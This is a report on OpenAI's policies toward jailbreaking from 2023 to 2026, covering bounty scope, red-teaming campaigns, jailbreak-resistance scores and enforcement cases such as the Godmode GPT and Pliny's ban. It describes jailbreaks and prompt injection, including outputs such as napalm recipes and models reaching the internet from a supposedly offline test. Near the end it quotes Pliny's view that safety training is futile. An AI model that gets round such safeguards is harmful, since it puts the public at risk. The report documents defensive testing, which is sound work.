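# OpenAI's policy on public jailbreaking, 2023–2026

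## Why OpenAI's bug bounties exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI trains its AI models to refuse certain requests and adds safeguards against harmful use, such as filters, monitoring and account checks. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what the training and safeguards should block. People have written and shared jailbreaks publicly for almost as long as ChatGPT has existed. OpenAI has invited some outsiders to attack its models, paid a few of them well, and warned or banned others. Throughout, it has excluded jailbreaks from its public bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws.

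The word "jailbreak" comes from smartphones, where it means bypassing the maker's restrictions to add one's own apps. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described an early community of people who bypassed chatbots' restrictions. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. One jailbreak got ChatGPT to explain how to pick a lock, which it would normally decline to do. Another got GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

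A software flaw is a mistake in code or configuration, such as a server that sends one customer's billing records to another. An engineer can find the faulty part, change it, and check that the attack no longer works. Most jailbreaks don't depend on a faulty part that an engineer could fix this way. The model is turning a prompt into text, as it normally does, but its training to refuse has not carried over to that prompt.

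In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or an email to hijack an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf). Unlike a jailbreaker, who is seeking a forbidden answer, the user whose agent is hijacked did not ask for the result and may never notice the attack. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz about a harmless early version. Riedl added invented facts to his own web page in text that human visitors could not see, and a day or two later Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated one of them.

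Red teaming means looking for all of these weaknesses by trying to make a system fail or cause harm. A company can give this work to its own staff or chosen experts, or open it to the public through a bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws. The bounty's published rules set its scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. Flaws outside that scope earn no reward. The rules often include a safe harbour, the company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

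### The Bugcrowd programme of April 2023

In the weeks before OpenAI opened its first bounty, its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's Twitter posts about jailbreaks. According to Metz, Brockman wrote that the company was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red teamers, and added, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." A reader could reasonably have expected a bounty for jailbreaks.

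On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a conventional security bounty. Bugcrowd, which runs such schemes for other companies, handled the reports and payments. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", although the usual range for a single flaw was $200 to $6,500, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Researchers could look for faults in ChatGPT, OpenAI's plug-ins, its login and payment systems, and the interface through which developers use its models. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, counted 14 accepted flaws and more than 500 sign-ups within about a day. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single payment of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50.

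OpenAI's bug bounty rules made problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope". Programmer DD's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* lists the rules' examples, which were jailbreaks and getting the model to say harmful things, give instructions for wrongdoing, or write malicious code. OpenAI made one exception, for prompts that also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. A prompt that exposed another customer's data could therefore qualify, but one that only made ChatGPT write malware would earn nothing. OpenAI asked people to report other problems with model behaviour through a separate form, without a reward, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

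The rules on ChatGPT's code tool show what kind of evidence OpenAI wanted in a report. ChatGPT can write and run Python programs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A later version of the rules, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, treated running code inside the sandbox as an intended feature and so out of scope. Researchers who believed they had broken out had to include the output of a system command that identifies the machine. Those two lines of text are enough to establish whether they had. A jailbreak has no equivalent test, because someone must read the answer and decide how harmful it is.

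### "Not individual, discrete bugs"

OpenAI explained on the Bugcrowd page that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium defended the exclusion in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Bischoping treated harmful output as a problem with the model's training and pointed out that companies often limit a bounty's scope so that they can follow up on every report.

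How well the reason holds depends on which safeguard failed. Filters and account checks are ordinary software. If a filter does not run on one route into a product, an engineer can fix that, and a jailbreak that relies on the gap is as discrete a bug as any in the programme. Blocking one known prompt is also quick, but it achieves little because people can reword the prompt. Jailbreaks that get past the model's own training are harder to fix. Developers have to train the model further on a range of similar prompts and check that it has not started refusing legitimate requests, and the fix may reach users only with a new model.

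Metz's 2023 reporting fits that last description. The lock-picking jailbreak worked on the original ChatGPT model but only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI said had stronger restrictions. Albert's site already had another jailbreak that worked on GPT-4, though. Riedl expected "sort of a race", with old jailbreaks failing as the models changed and people finding new ones. So OpenAI was probably right about most of the jailbreaks in circulation when it wrote the rules.

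The number of possible reports is a better reason for not paying for jailbreaks than the difficulty of fixing them. OpenAI set up a form for the reports, so it wanted them despite that difficulty. But Pringle noted that OpenAI promised credit only for a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change", and neither half of that condition works for jailbreaks. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, so it is hard to say which reporter found it first. Had OpenAI paid its $200 minimum for every working prompt, a thousand rewordings would have cost it $200,000 and revealed only one weakness, and its researchers would have had to read them all.

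Companies that reward only software flaws have since struggled with the volume of reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Google froze its bounty for open-source software that autumn, and Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported complaints from technology companies that poor AI-written reports were hiding the real ones. Reviewers can at least reject a software report when its demonstration fails to run, but a jailbreak report may consist of only one prompt and one answer. A language model can produce such reports in bulk, and many would be genuine.

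These objections apply to an unlimited bounty but not to a limited one, and several limited bounties exist. Anthropic, a rival developer, offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for verified universal jailbreaks, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions, so a company that asks for one need not pay for every stray bad answer. OpenAI also runs a private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks (OpenAI, 2026).

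0DIN, a bounty scheme for flaws in generative AI, goes further and accepts jailbreaks as a standing category. Its exclusions vary by model. For IBM's Granite, it pays nothing for jailbreaks that yield copyrighted material or information on illicit substances. 0DIN also publishes a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, which helps in spotting duplicates, and a reproducible method for scoring severity. OpenAI's 2023 rules had neither for model behaviour. OpenAI's objection still has force on whether the makers of the listed models can fix the flaws 0DIN buys.

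### Secrecy and safe harbour

Researchers who joined the 2023 programme had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of a report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She argued that the best researchers will not sign a non-disclosure agreement without guaranteed pay, and that the public should hear about dangerous flaws that a company decides not to fix. She was objecting to the terms for software flaws. The programme excluded jailbreaks, so people who posted them publicly gave up no reward, a side effect that OpenAI may not have wanted.

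OpenAI later softened the terms for some software flaws. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a policy on how it assigns CVE identifiers, the reference numbers the industry uses to catalogue known vulnerabilities. The policy asks reporters to say nothing in public while OpenAI works on a fix, and commits OpenAI to agreeing a disclosure timetable with them afterwards. It covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and "policy bypasses", although OpenAI groups these together as "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

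Under the 2023 rules, anyone who used threats or extortion would lose safe harbour, but it was less clear whether an honest jailbreaker had it. According to Programmer DD's summary, OpenAI authorised tests "within the scope of this policy". ChatGPT was a system in scope but jailbreaks were an issue out of scope, so a researcher could not have told from that wording whether jailbreaking ChatGPT was authorised. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models but might suspend or ban those who kept breaking its policies. The general statement on OpenAI's disclosure page does not resolve the question. OpenAI writes there that it values "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to the bounty page for the detailed rules.

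### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). Bugcrowd hosts both programmes. The new one follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two.

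OpenAI listed three categories. The first covers its agents, including the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. Researchers can report a prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private information, an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or other agent behaviour with "plausible and material harm". Attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as email and databases, also count. The second category is OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals details of a model's reasoning that OpenAI keeps private. The third is account and platform integrity, which includes ways to get past the controls on automated use or evade a suspension.

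A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The threshold is demanding enough to exclude an attack that works one time in five, even though someone who planted the text where 1,000 agents would read it could expect to hijack about 200 of them.

This is a change from 2023. Prompt injection is a failure of model behaviour and can be as hard to fix by editing code as a jailbreak is, but OpenAI agreed to pay for reports of it once it had written a test that a report could pass. Who is harmed explains what OpenAI now pays for better than how easily the problem can be fixed. A hijacked agent harms a user who did nothing wrong, whereas a successful jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, and any harm comes later and to other people. The second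 category fits the same pattern, because a prompt that gets a model to print reasoning it should withhold is effectively a jailbreak, but one that harms OpenAI.

Jailbreaks as such stayed out of scope. OpenAI's examples were mild, such as a model using rude language or giving information that anyone could find with a search engine, and they do little to explain why serious jailbreaks should be excluded too. For those, OpenAI pointed to the private campaigns it occasionally runs on particular harms. A flaw outside the three categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wording of the requirement for a discrete fix has barely changed since 2023. According to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the aim is likewise "to reward for bug fixes", and requests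 for general improvements earn nothing. A jailbreak that depends on a hole in a filter might therefore qualify, but one that depends on the model's training almost certainly would not.

When the safety programme launched, its top reward was $7,500 per report, with the amount at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI had already raised the maximum for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Typical payments were much closer. Quinn found that the safety programme had paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500, while the security programme had paid 417 since 2023 and averaged $590.95 over the previous three months.

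In November 2026 OpenAI increased its security rewards again. According to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, critical flaws in its core products now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Part of the extra money is for well-made reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker can exploit it. Someone reporting a jailbreak can demonstrate the harm just as vividly, but there is usually no bug to isolate.

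## The Red Teaming Network: testing by selected experts

In spring 2023 Brockman raised two ideas, a bounty and a network of red teamers. The bounty excluded jailbreaks, but the network let some outsiders get paid to look for them. OpenAI announced the network in September 2023 with an open call for experts. It had already worked with outside testers on particular launches, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and now wanted a standing list of testers.

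Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, child safety, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages). It looked for people with expertise in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted members from many countries and under-represented groups, and people fluent in more than one language.

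OpenAI accepted members on a rolling basis and chose among them for each project, so joining did not guarantee work. A member might give as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid members for their time on projects, though the call did not give a rate. Paying for time avoids the disputes over duplicate reports that a jailbreak bounty would cause.

In return, members worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and their work could stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their other research and discuss red teaming in general with one another. OpenAI pointed out that it had published many earlier findings in blog posts and system cards (its safety reports on new models). Someone who had been posting jailbreaks for free could now earn money from the same skill, but OpenAI would decide what to make public about the results. OpenAI's usage policies also named the network in an exemption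 from the rule against bypassing safeguards.

### What became of the network

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI added a note that it might reopen them "in the near future", but it seems never to have done so. In November 2026 the page still listed applications as closed, and the note was gone. In the questions and answers on the same page, OpenAI still promised to "re-evaluate" future openings.

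Members of the network did get work, including testing o1, a reasoning model from 2024. OpenAI reported in the o1 system card that testers sometimes preferred the older GPT-4o because it explained its refusals more fully. When testers asked how to attach a rope for rock climbing, o1 gave more detail than GPT-4o, which could lead people to rely on o1 for dangerous tasks. OpenAI (2025) still referred to an "extensive Red Teaming Network" in a February update on its voluntary safety commitments.

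By then OpenAI was recruiting in other ways. In December 2024, its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release. For a 2026 contest on biological risks, OpenAI took applications and also invited what its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* called a vetted list of trusted testers. OpenAI may still call on network members, but its account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not mention the network.

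### How OpenAI runs a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by OpenAI staff, gives the fullest description of the method. It divides a campaign into four steps.

OpenAI begins by choosing the testers. Its own staff decide which risks matter most, using early test results and what they expect the model to be able to do. They try to state each risk as a question about who might harm whom, and how. For GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misinformation and bias mattered more. The outside experts can then widen or sharpen the questions.

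Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will see. An early version without safeguards helps show what the model could do in the worst case, but it is harder to use and the findings may be out of date by release. A version with most safeguards lets testers look for jailbreaks that would work after release. Only the released product has every safeguard, including account enforcement, and by then users have access to it too.

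In the third step, OpenAI gives the testers instructions and access to the model. Testers looking for unknown risks may be free to choose what they test, while others get a set list of threats. Some use the ordinary product, some use the programming interface, which lets them run many prompts automatically, and some use a special platform that shows several answers side by side. OpenAI asks them to record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and how serious they think it is and why.

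Finally, OpenAI sorts the findings and turns some of them into repeatable tests. Staff check whether an existing policy covers each example, and if none does, they may write a new policy or change how the model should behave. With DALL-E 3, testers found jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, as well as gaps around misinformation and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused each bad prompt or rewrote it sufficiently.

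That last step partly addresses OpenAI's own objection to paying for jailbreaks. A single jailbreak becomes much more useful as the basis for a test that covers hundreds of variations and that OpenAI can rerun on later models. The first prompt doesn't have to come from an invited expert, though a public report would need the same careful notes.

### The limits OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues don't present red teaming as sufficient. A campaign tests a model at one moment, and the model may change afterwards. A campaign also takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can damage their mental health, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and psychological support. Early access may also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

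The paper also raises concerns about information hazards, meaning knowledge that helps people do harm. A new jailbreak found by a tester could speed up misuse if it leaked, so the paper recommends strict access control and responsible disclosure. The risk of a leak is the best justification for the NDA. It is a weaker justification for keeping findings confidential indefinitely, because a jailbreak that no longer works on any available model is much less dangerous.

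Judging the answers also gets harder. Only a few people can tell whether a model's advice on advanced virology would work. This may be part of why OpenAI now relies visibly on specialist organisations rather than on a broad list of people giving a few hours each.

### What testers found in GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can hold a spoken conversation. More than 100 outside testers had access to it over several months. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to figures OpenAI gave in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

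While testing speech, testers found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. This was unsettling and could enable fraud and impersonation. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and used the testers' data to develop safeguards and tests that detect when it departs from them. Ahmad and colleagues explain that because the recordings covered so many accents, OpenAI could also use them to check whether the model performed as well, and refused as reliably, for different speakers.

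A jailbreak contest would probably have missed this fault, since contestants try to get forbidden answers and the voice imitation was an accident. Invited testers have also found ways round safeguards. They discovered a category of prompts that got past DALL-E 2's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch.

### Who tests now

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with the American and British government AI safety institutes and with the independent organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

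The list was similar for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rates as having a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for deception and other unwanted behaviour. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, focused on jailbreaks.

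OpenAI reports jailbreak resistance in several ways. The simplest uses a fixed set of prompts that AI models wrote when instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The score is the percentage of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
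| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra's improvement over the older models is large, but partly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card. Two days before the card came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quoted the cybersecurity figures for Sol and Astra without that explanation. Astra's own scores are better evidence of its resistance to attack. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's style. About one cybersecurity attack in twelve still succeeded, but the test left out filters and monitoring, which would stop some of the attacks that got through.

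Because real attackers can try again, OpenAI also uses attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, and it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. This is a much harder standard, since a model that resists 99% of attempts has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row, if the attempts are independent. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

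The four private organisations attacked the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI gave them "grey-box" access, which let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. An ordinary user would see much less. The testers sent OpenAI their full attempts so that it could reproduce and fix what they found.

None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do something OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it able to do the task well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checked the second condition with a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The criteria are sensible because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use to a criminal. However, the testers may have found lesser jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not report how many. OpenAI's own automated searches found new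 jailbreaks that got models to help develop attacks, and it added protections against them. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

SecureBio's results are less reassuring. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got an answer of some substance, although SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the risk of such answers varies widely. Astra also allowed a smaller share of harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

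### Invited testing and its critics

OpenAI argues that independent assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find the results one hopes for when testing one's own work. Outside experts also bring knowledge that its staff lack, and they can test before release, so OpenAI can fix problems before users encounter them.

OpenAI can also give selected testers access that would be reckless to offer the public. The UK AISI began testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025). The institute used non-public tools and specially configured versions of the systems, and met OpenAI roughly once a week. It found failures that an outside attacker would have struggled to reproduce, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the next round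 of tests.

Restricting testing to trusted people does not always contain the risk, however, because vetting them offers little protection against mistakes in the test setup. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had run hacking tests that should have had no internet connection, but a setup mistake let the models get online.

Outside critics object that OpenAI controls too much of the process. Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested GPT models for OpenAI, at a time when no federal law governed such testing. It concluded that "incomplete transparency and a lack of true independent oversight" put the public at risk. OpenAI picks and pays the testers, its staff set the first list of questions, and it decides how much of the evidence goes into the system card. OpenAI published only a summary of a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards, partly because the details might help attackers.

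According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's terms, OpenAI reviews testers' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and pay never depends on whether the findings are favourable. The Astra card gives this some support, because OpenAI included unflattering remarks in it. Apollo had only three days for its tests and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way. The UK AISI wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of whether the model's reasoning could be monitored.

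Those remarks weaken the charge that OpenAI hides bad news, but they strengthen the complaint about control, since OpenAI sets the release date and decides when testers get access. The jailbreak results are even harder to check because OpenAI has not named the four organisations involved, so readers can't question them as they could question Apollo about its three days. Open testing is clearly better for checking results, because anyone can try a publicly posted jailbreak, at least until OpenAI blocks it.

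Ahmad and colleagues concede part of the critics' point, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers discover. In 2026 OpenAI published its recommendations for independent testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, and said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. A shared scale would let readers compare one company's "no qualifying jailbreak" with another's. It would meet the demand for outside thresholds only if people other than the developers had a say in setting them.

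## The rule against bypassing safeguards and its enforcement

Invited testers have OpenAI's permission to look for jailbreaks. Everyone else uses its products under the usage policies, which list what people may not do with its models, and the terms of use, the contract under which OpenAI can close an account. Both documents prohibit bypassing OpenAI's safeguards. In 2024 the usage policies included an exception for independent research, but OpenAI had removed it by late 2025.

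### The usage policies

In January 2024 OpenAI issued usage policies with four rules for all users of its services. The fourth, "Respect our safeguards", prohibited circumventing safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work, as it did with members of the Red Teaming Network, or the work was related to research that followed OpenAI's Sharing & Publication Policy. WiredWhite AI has a copy of the policies on its website.

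The research exception required no application. An academic who tested jailbreaks and published the results within OpenAI's rules had a reasonable but not certain case for relying on it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that they emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from the usage policies and got no reply.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October, contain neither exception. Under the heading "Protect people", OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism, weapons development and gambling, but defines neither phrase. OpenAI had put the new version on its website by 3 October. The changelog describes it only as "a universal set of policies" for all products and doesn't mention that the exemption was removed.

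The word "unsolicited" may preserve part of the old exemption, since experts whom OpenAI asks to run tests are presumably still protected. Independent researchers lost their protection because OpenAI does not ask for their work. OpenAI has not explained the change. It may have wanted a rule that is easier to enforce, because anyone it catches jailbreaking can claim to be doing research.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, keep both bans and add a third. Users must not try to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, reverse engineering or unauthorised access. This third ban is in a new section on training other models, where OpenAI argues that a model trained on its models' outputs can gain their capabilities without their safeguards.

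The same section permits research in the form of "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its limits on training. This overlaps with the ban, because a university group that measures how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests is both evaluating a model and testing its safety without an invitation. The permission probably doesn't override the ban, but OpenAI does not explain the boundary between them.

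OpenAI now also offers exceptions to "specific partners", case by case. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require a written agreement. OpenAI's only example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A safety researcher could perhaps obtain an exception too, but under the 2024 wording, researchers could judge for themselves whether they qualified.

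### The terms of use and the publication policy

OpenAI's terms of use have also become stricter. In the March 2023 version, OpenAI prohibited attempts to discover the source code or "underlying components" of its models but had no separate clause on bypassing safety measures. Users had to follow the usage policies and promptly report any vulnerability they discovered. By December 2024, OpenAI had added a ban on bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research. The January 2024 usage policies were still in force then, so a researcher could have qualified for the exemption in those policies while breaching the terms of use.

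The ban remains in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user has broken the terms or the usage policies, or that the use could cause "risk or harm" to anyone, including OpenAI. Users can appeal to its support team. A private arbitrator decides most disputes that go further, and OpenAI generally limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year. The terms also state that OpenAI doesn't give up its right to enforce a rule by delaying, so someone who has posted jailbreaks for years without trouble can't assume that OpenAI permits them.

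The same terms require users to follow the Sharing & Publication Policy, which is much friendlier to researchers. The version on OpenAI's website in July 2026 still welcomed research on the company's API, "especially to understand and improve potential weaknesses and safety or bias problems". OpenAI listed misuse and red teaming among the subjects it most wanted researchers with subsidised access to study. It also wanted to know whether models could stay safe "even under adversarial inputs", and researchers would find that difficult to test without using such inputs.

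On the page where it invites researchers to study its models' weaknesses, OpenAI reserves the right to take unspecified "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse. People who post a model's output must leave out anything that breaks OpenAI's content policy or may offend others, which would rule out most of what a successful jailbreak produces. Parts of the page are clearly old, including a suggested acknowledgement for authors who use GPT-3, and OpenAI may have forgotten to update it. Until it does, its invitation to study weaknesses conflicts with its ban, in a separate document, on the tests that would reveal them.

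### How OpenAI enforces the rule

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the general enforcement process. Automated systems look for possible violations in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review the flagged activity in context, because software can miss what a user intended. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The post lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among prohibited conduct, but it is mainly about violence, so it may not describe how staff treat a harmless jailbreak.

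A user may get a warning first. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists circumventing safety filters and exploiting vulnerabilities to generate banned content as common reasons. A warning does not suspend the account, but further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI advises users to avoid prompts that may produce disallowed content. This is sensible advice for most people, but anyone testing whether the filters work can't follow it, because the tests require such prompts.

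OpenAI cites the safety of its users and the public as the reason for the rule and its enforcement. It reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Three cases from 2024 and 2025 give some idea of how it has used this discretion. They all predate the October 2025 wording, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI does under the current rules.

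### The Godmode GPT

The best-known public jailbreaker of OpenAI's models is an anonymous person who goes by Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10.30am Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak on X at 2.29pm, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Anyone could paste the jailbreak into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

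On 29 May Pliny released "Godmode", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures with instructions and can share. Pliny had built the jailbreak into it, so visitors did not need to know a prompt. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) reported that it gave instructions for making methamphetamine and napalm. OpenAI removed it within hours, but by then the post had spread on X and the news site Futurism had covered it.

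OpenAI told Futurism that it was aware of the Godmode GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies", in a statement that BGR quoted. It did not name the policy. Godmode circumvented safeguards, but it also produced drug and weapon recipes, which OpenAI would have had reason to remove regardless of how Pliny had obtained them. The timing also does not show whether OpenAI acted because of the danger or the publicity.

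The removal shows that OpenAI would not host a ready-made jailbreak on its own website. Even a company that welcomed jailbreak research could defend that policy, because a researcher can demonstrate a weakness with a screenshot, without giving the public a tool that produces forbidden answers. BGR pointed out that people could probably have found the same information online, though more slowly. That makes this leak less serious, but OpenAI could hardly check every answer before deciding whether to leave the tool up.

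### The warnings over o1's reasoning

OpenAI introduced its o1 model on 12 September 2024, as Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) recounts. The model works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI hid those steps and showed users a second model's summary of them. People soon tried to uncover the hidden steps, some with jailbreaks.

OpenAI responded by emailing users that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received one of the emails and complained about it on Twitter, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*.

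Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warnings, and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. On OpenAI's forum, one participant in the thread *New reasoning models* reported that asking o1 how it reasoned produced a policy error. In another thread, *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, a user complained of many false positives and of a problem that had lasted a month without a response from staff. Users were guessing about a system they couldn't see into, but their reports make it likely that OpenAI's filter flagged some people who were only curious.

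OpenAI had said it hid the model's reasoning because it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, and so did not want to train the model to make it presentable to the public. It also acknowledged that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, objected that hiding how a model had evaluated a prompt was "a big step backwards" for people who build on it.

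OpenAI used the word "safeguards" to cover hiding o1's reasoning, which protected its business as well as the public. A user who saw the reasoning would not usually have learned anything dangerous, but a competitor could have trained a model on it. The 2026 policy supports this reading, since OpenAI put the explicit ban on extracting reasoning in the section about rival models and not under "Protect people". Researchers in OpenAI's safety bounty programme, which rewards reports of leaked reasoning, presumably have permission to look for it, but anyone who does so outside the programme risks being banned.

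Landymore reported threats but no actual bans. OpenAI has not published how many people it warned or whether any of them lost access, so the episode is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to protect than of how severely it punished people.

### Pliny's ban and reinstatement

OpenAI deactivated Pliny's account on 1 April 2025, then restored it a day later and apologised for the error. Pliny had by then been publishing jailbreaks of OpenAI's models for almost a year. Since OpenAI called this ban a mistake, it probably did not ban everyone it knew to be breaking the rule.

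However, OpenAI has not explained the error. An automated system may have misread a conversation, a reviewer may have applied the wrong rule, or someone may have decided that banning a famous jailbreaker looked bad. An unknown researcher could expect to be reinstated too if the fault was technical, but not if Pliny's fame got the account back. In either case, the reinstatement gave nobody permission to jailbreak, and OpenAI's rules were stricter six months later.

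### Pliny's defence of public jailbreaking

On *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny argued that people who find weaknesses should share them openly so that others can study them. Pliny appeared with a fellow hacker known as John V., and both belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and open-source work on AI security. Pliny declined to take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic in a dispute that included a demand for open data.

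Pliny also thinks the safeguards do little good. The episode notes call them "security theater" and argue that locking down a model is futile when open-source models are close behind. Latent Space distinguishes security, which protects the surrounding system to prevent real damage such as data leaks, from safety training. Pliny thinks such training is ineffective and says it "lobotomizes" models, making them less capable. According to the notes, the real safety work happens in the physical world.

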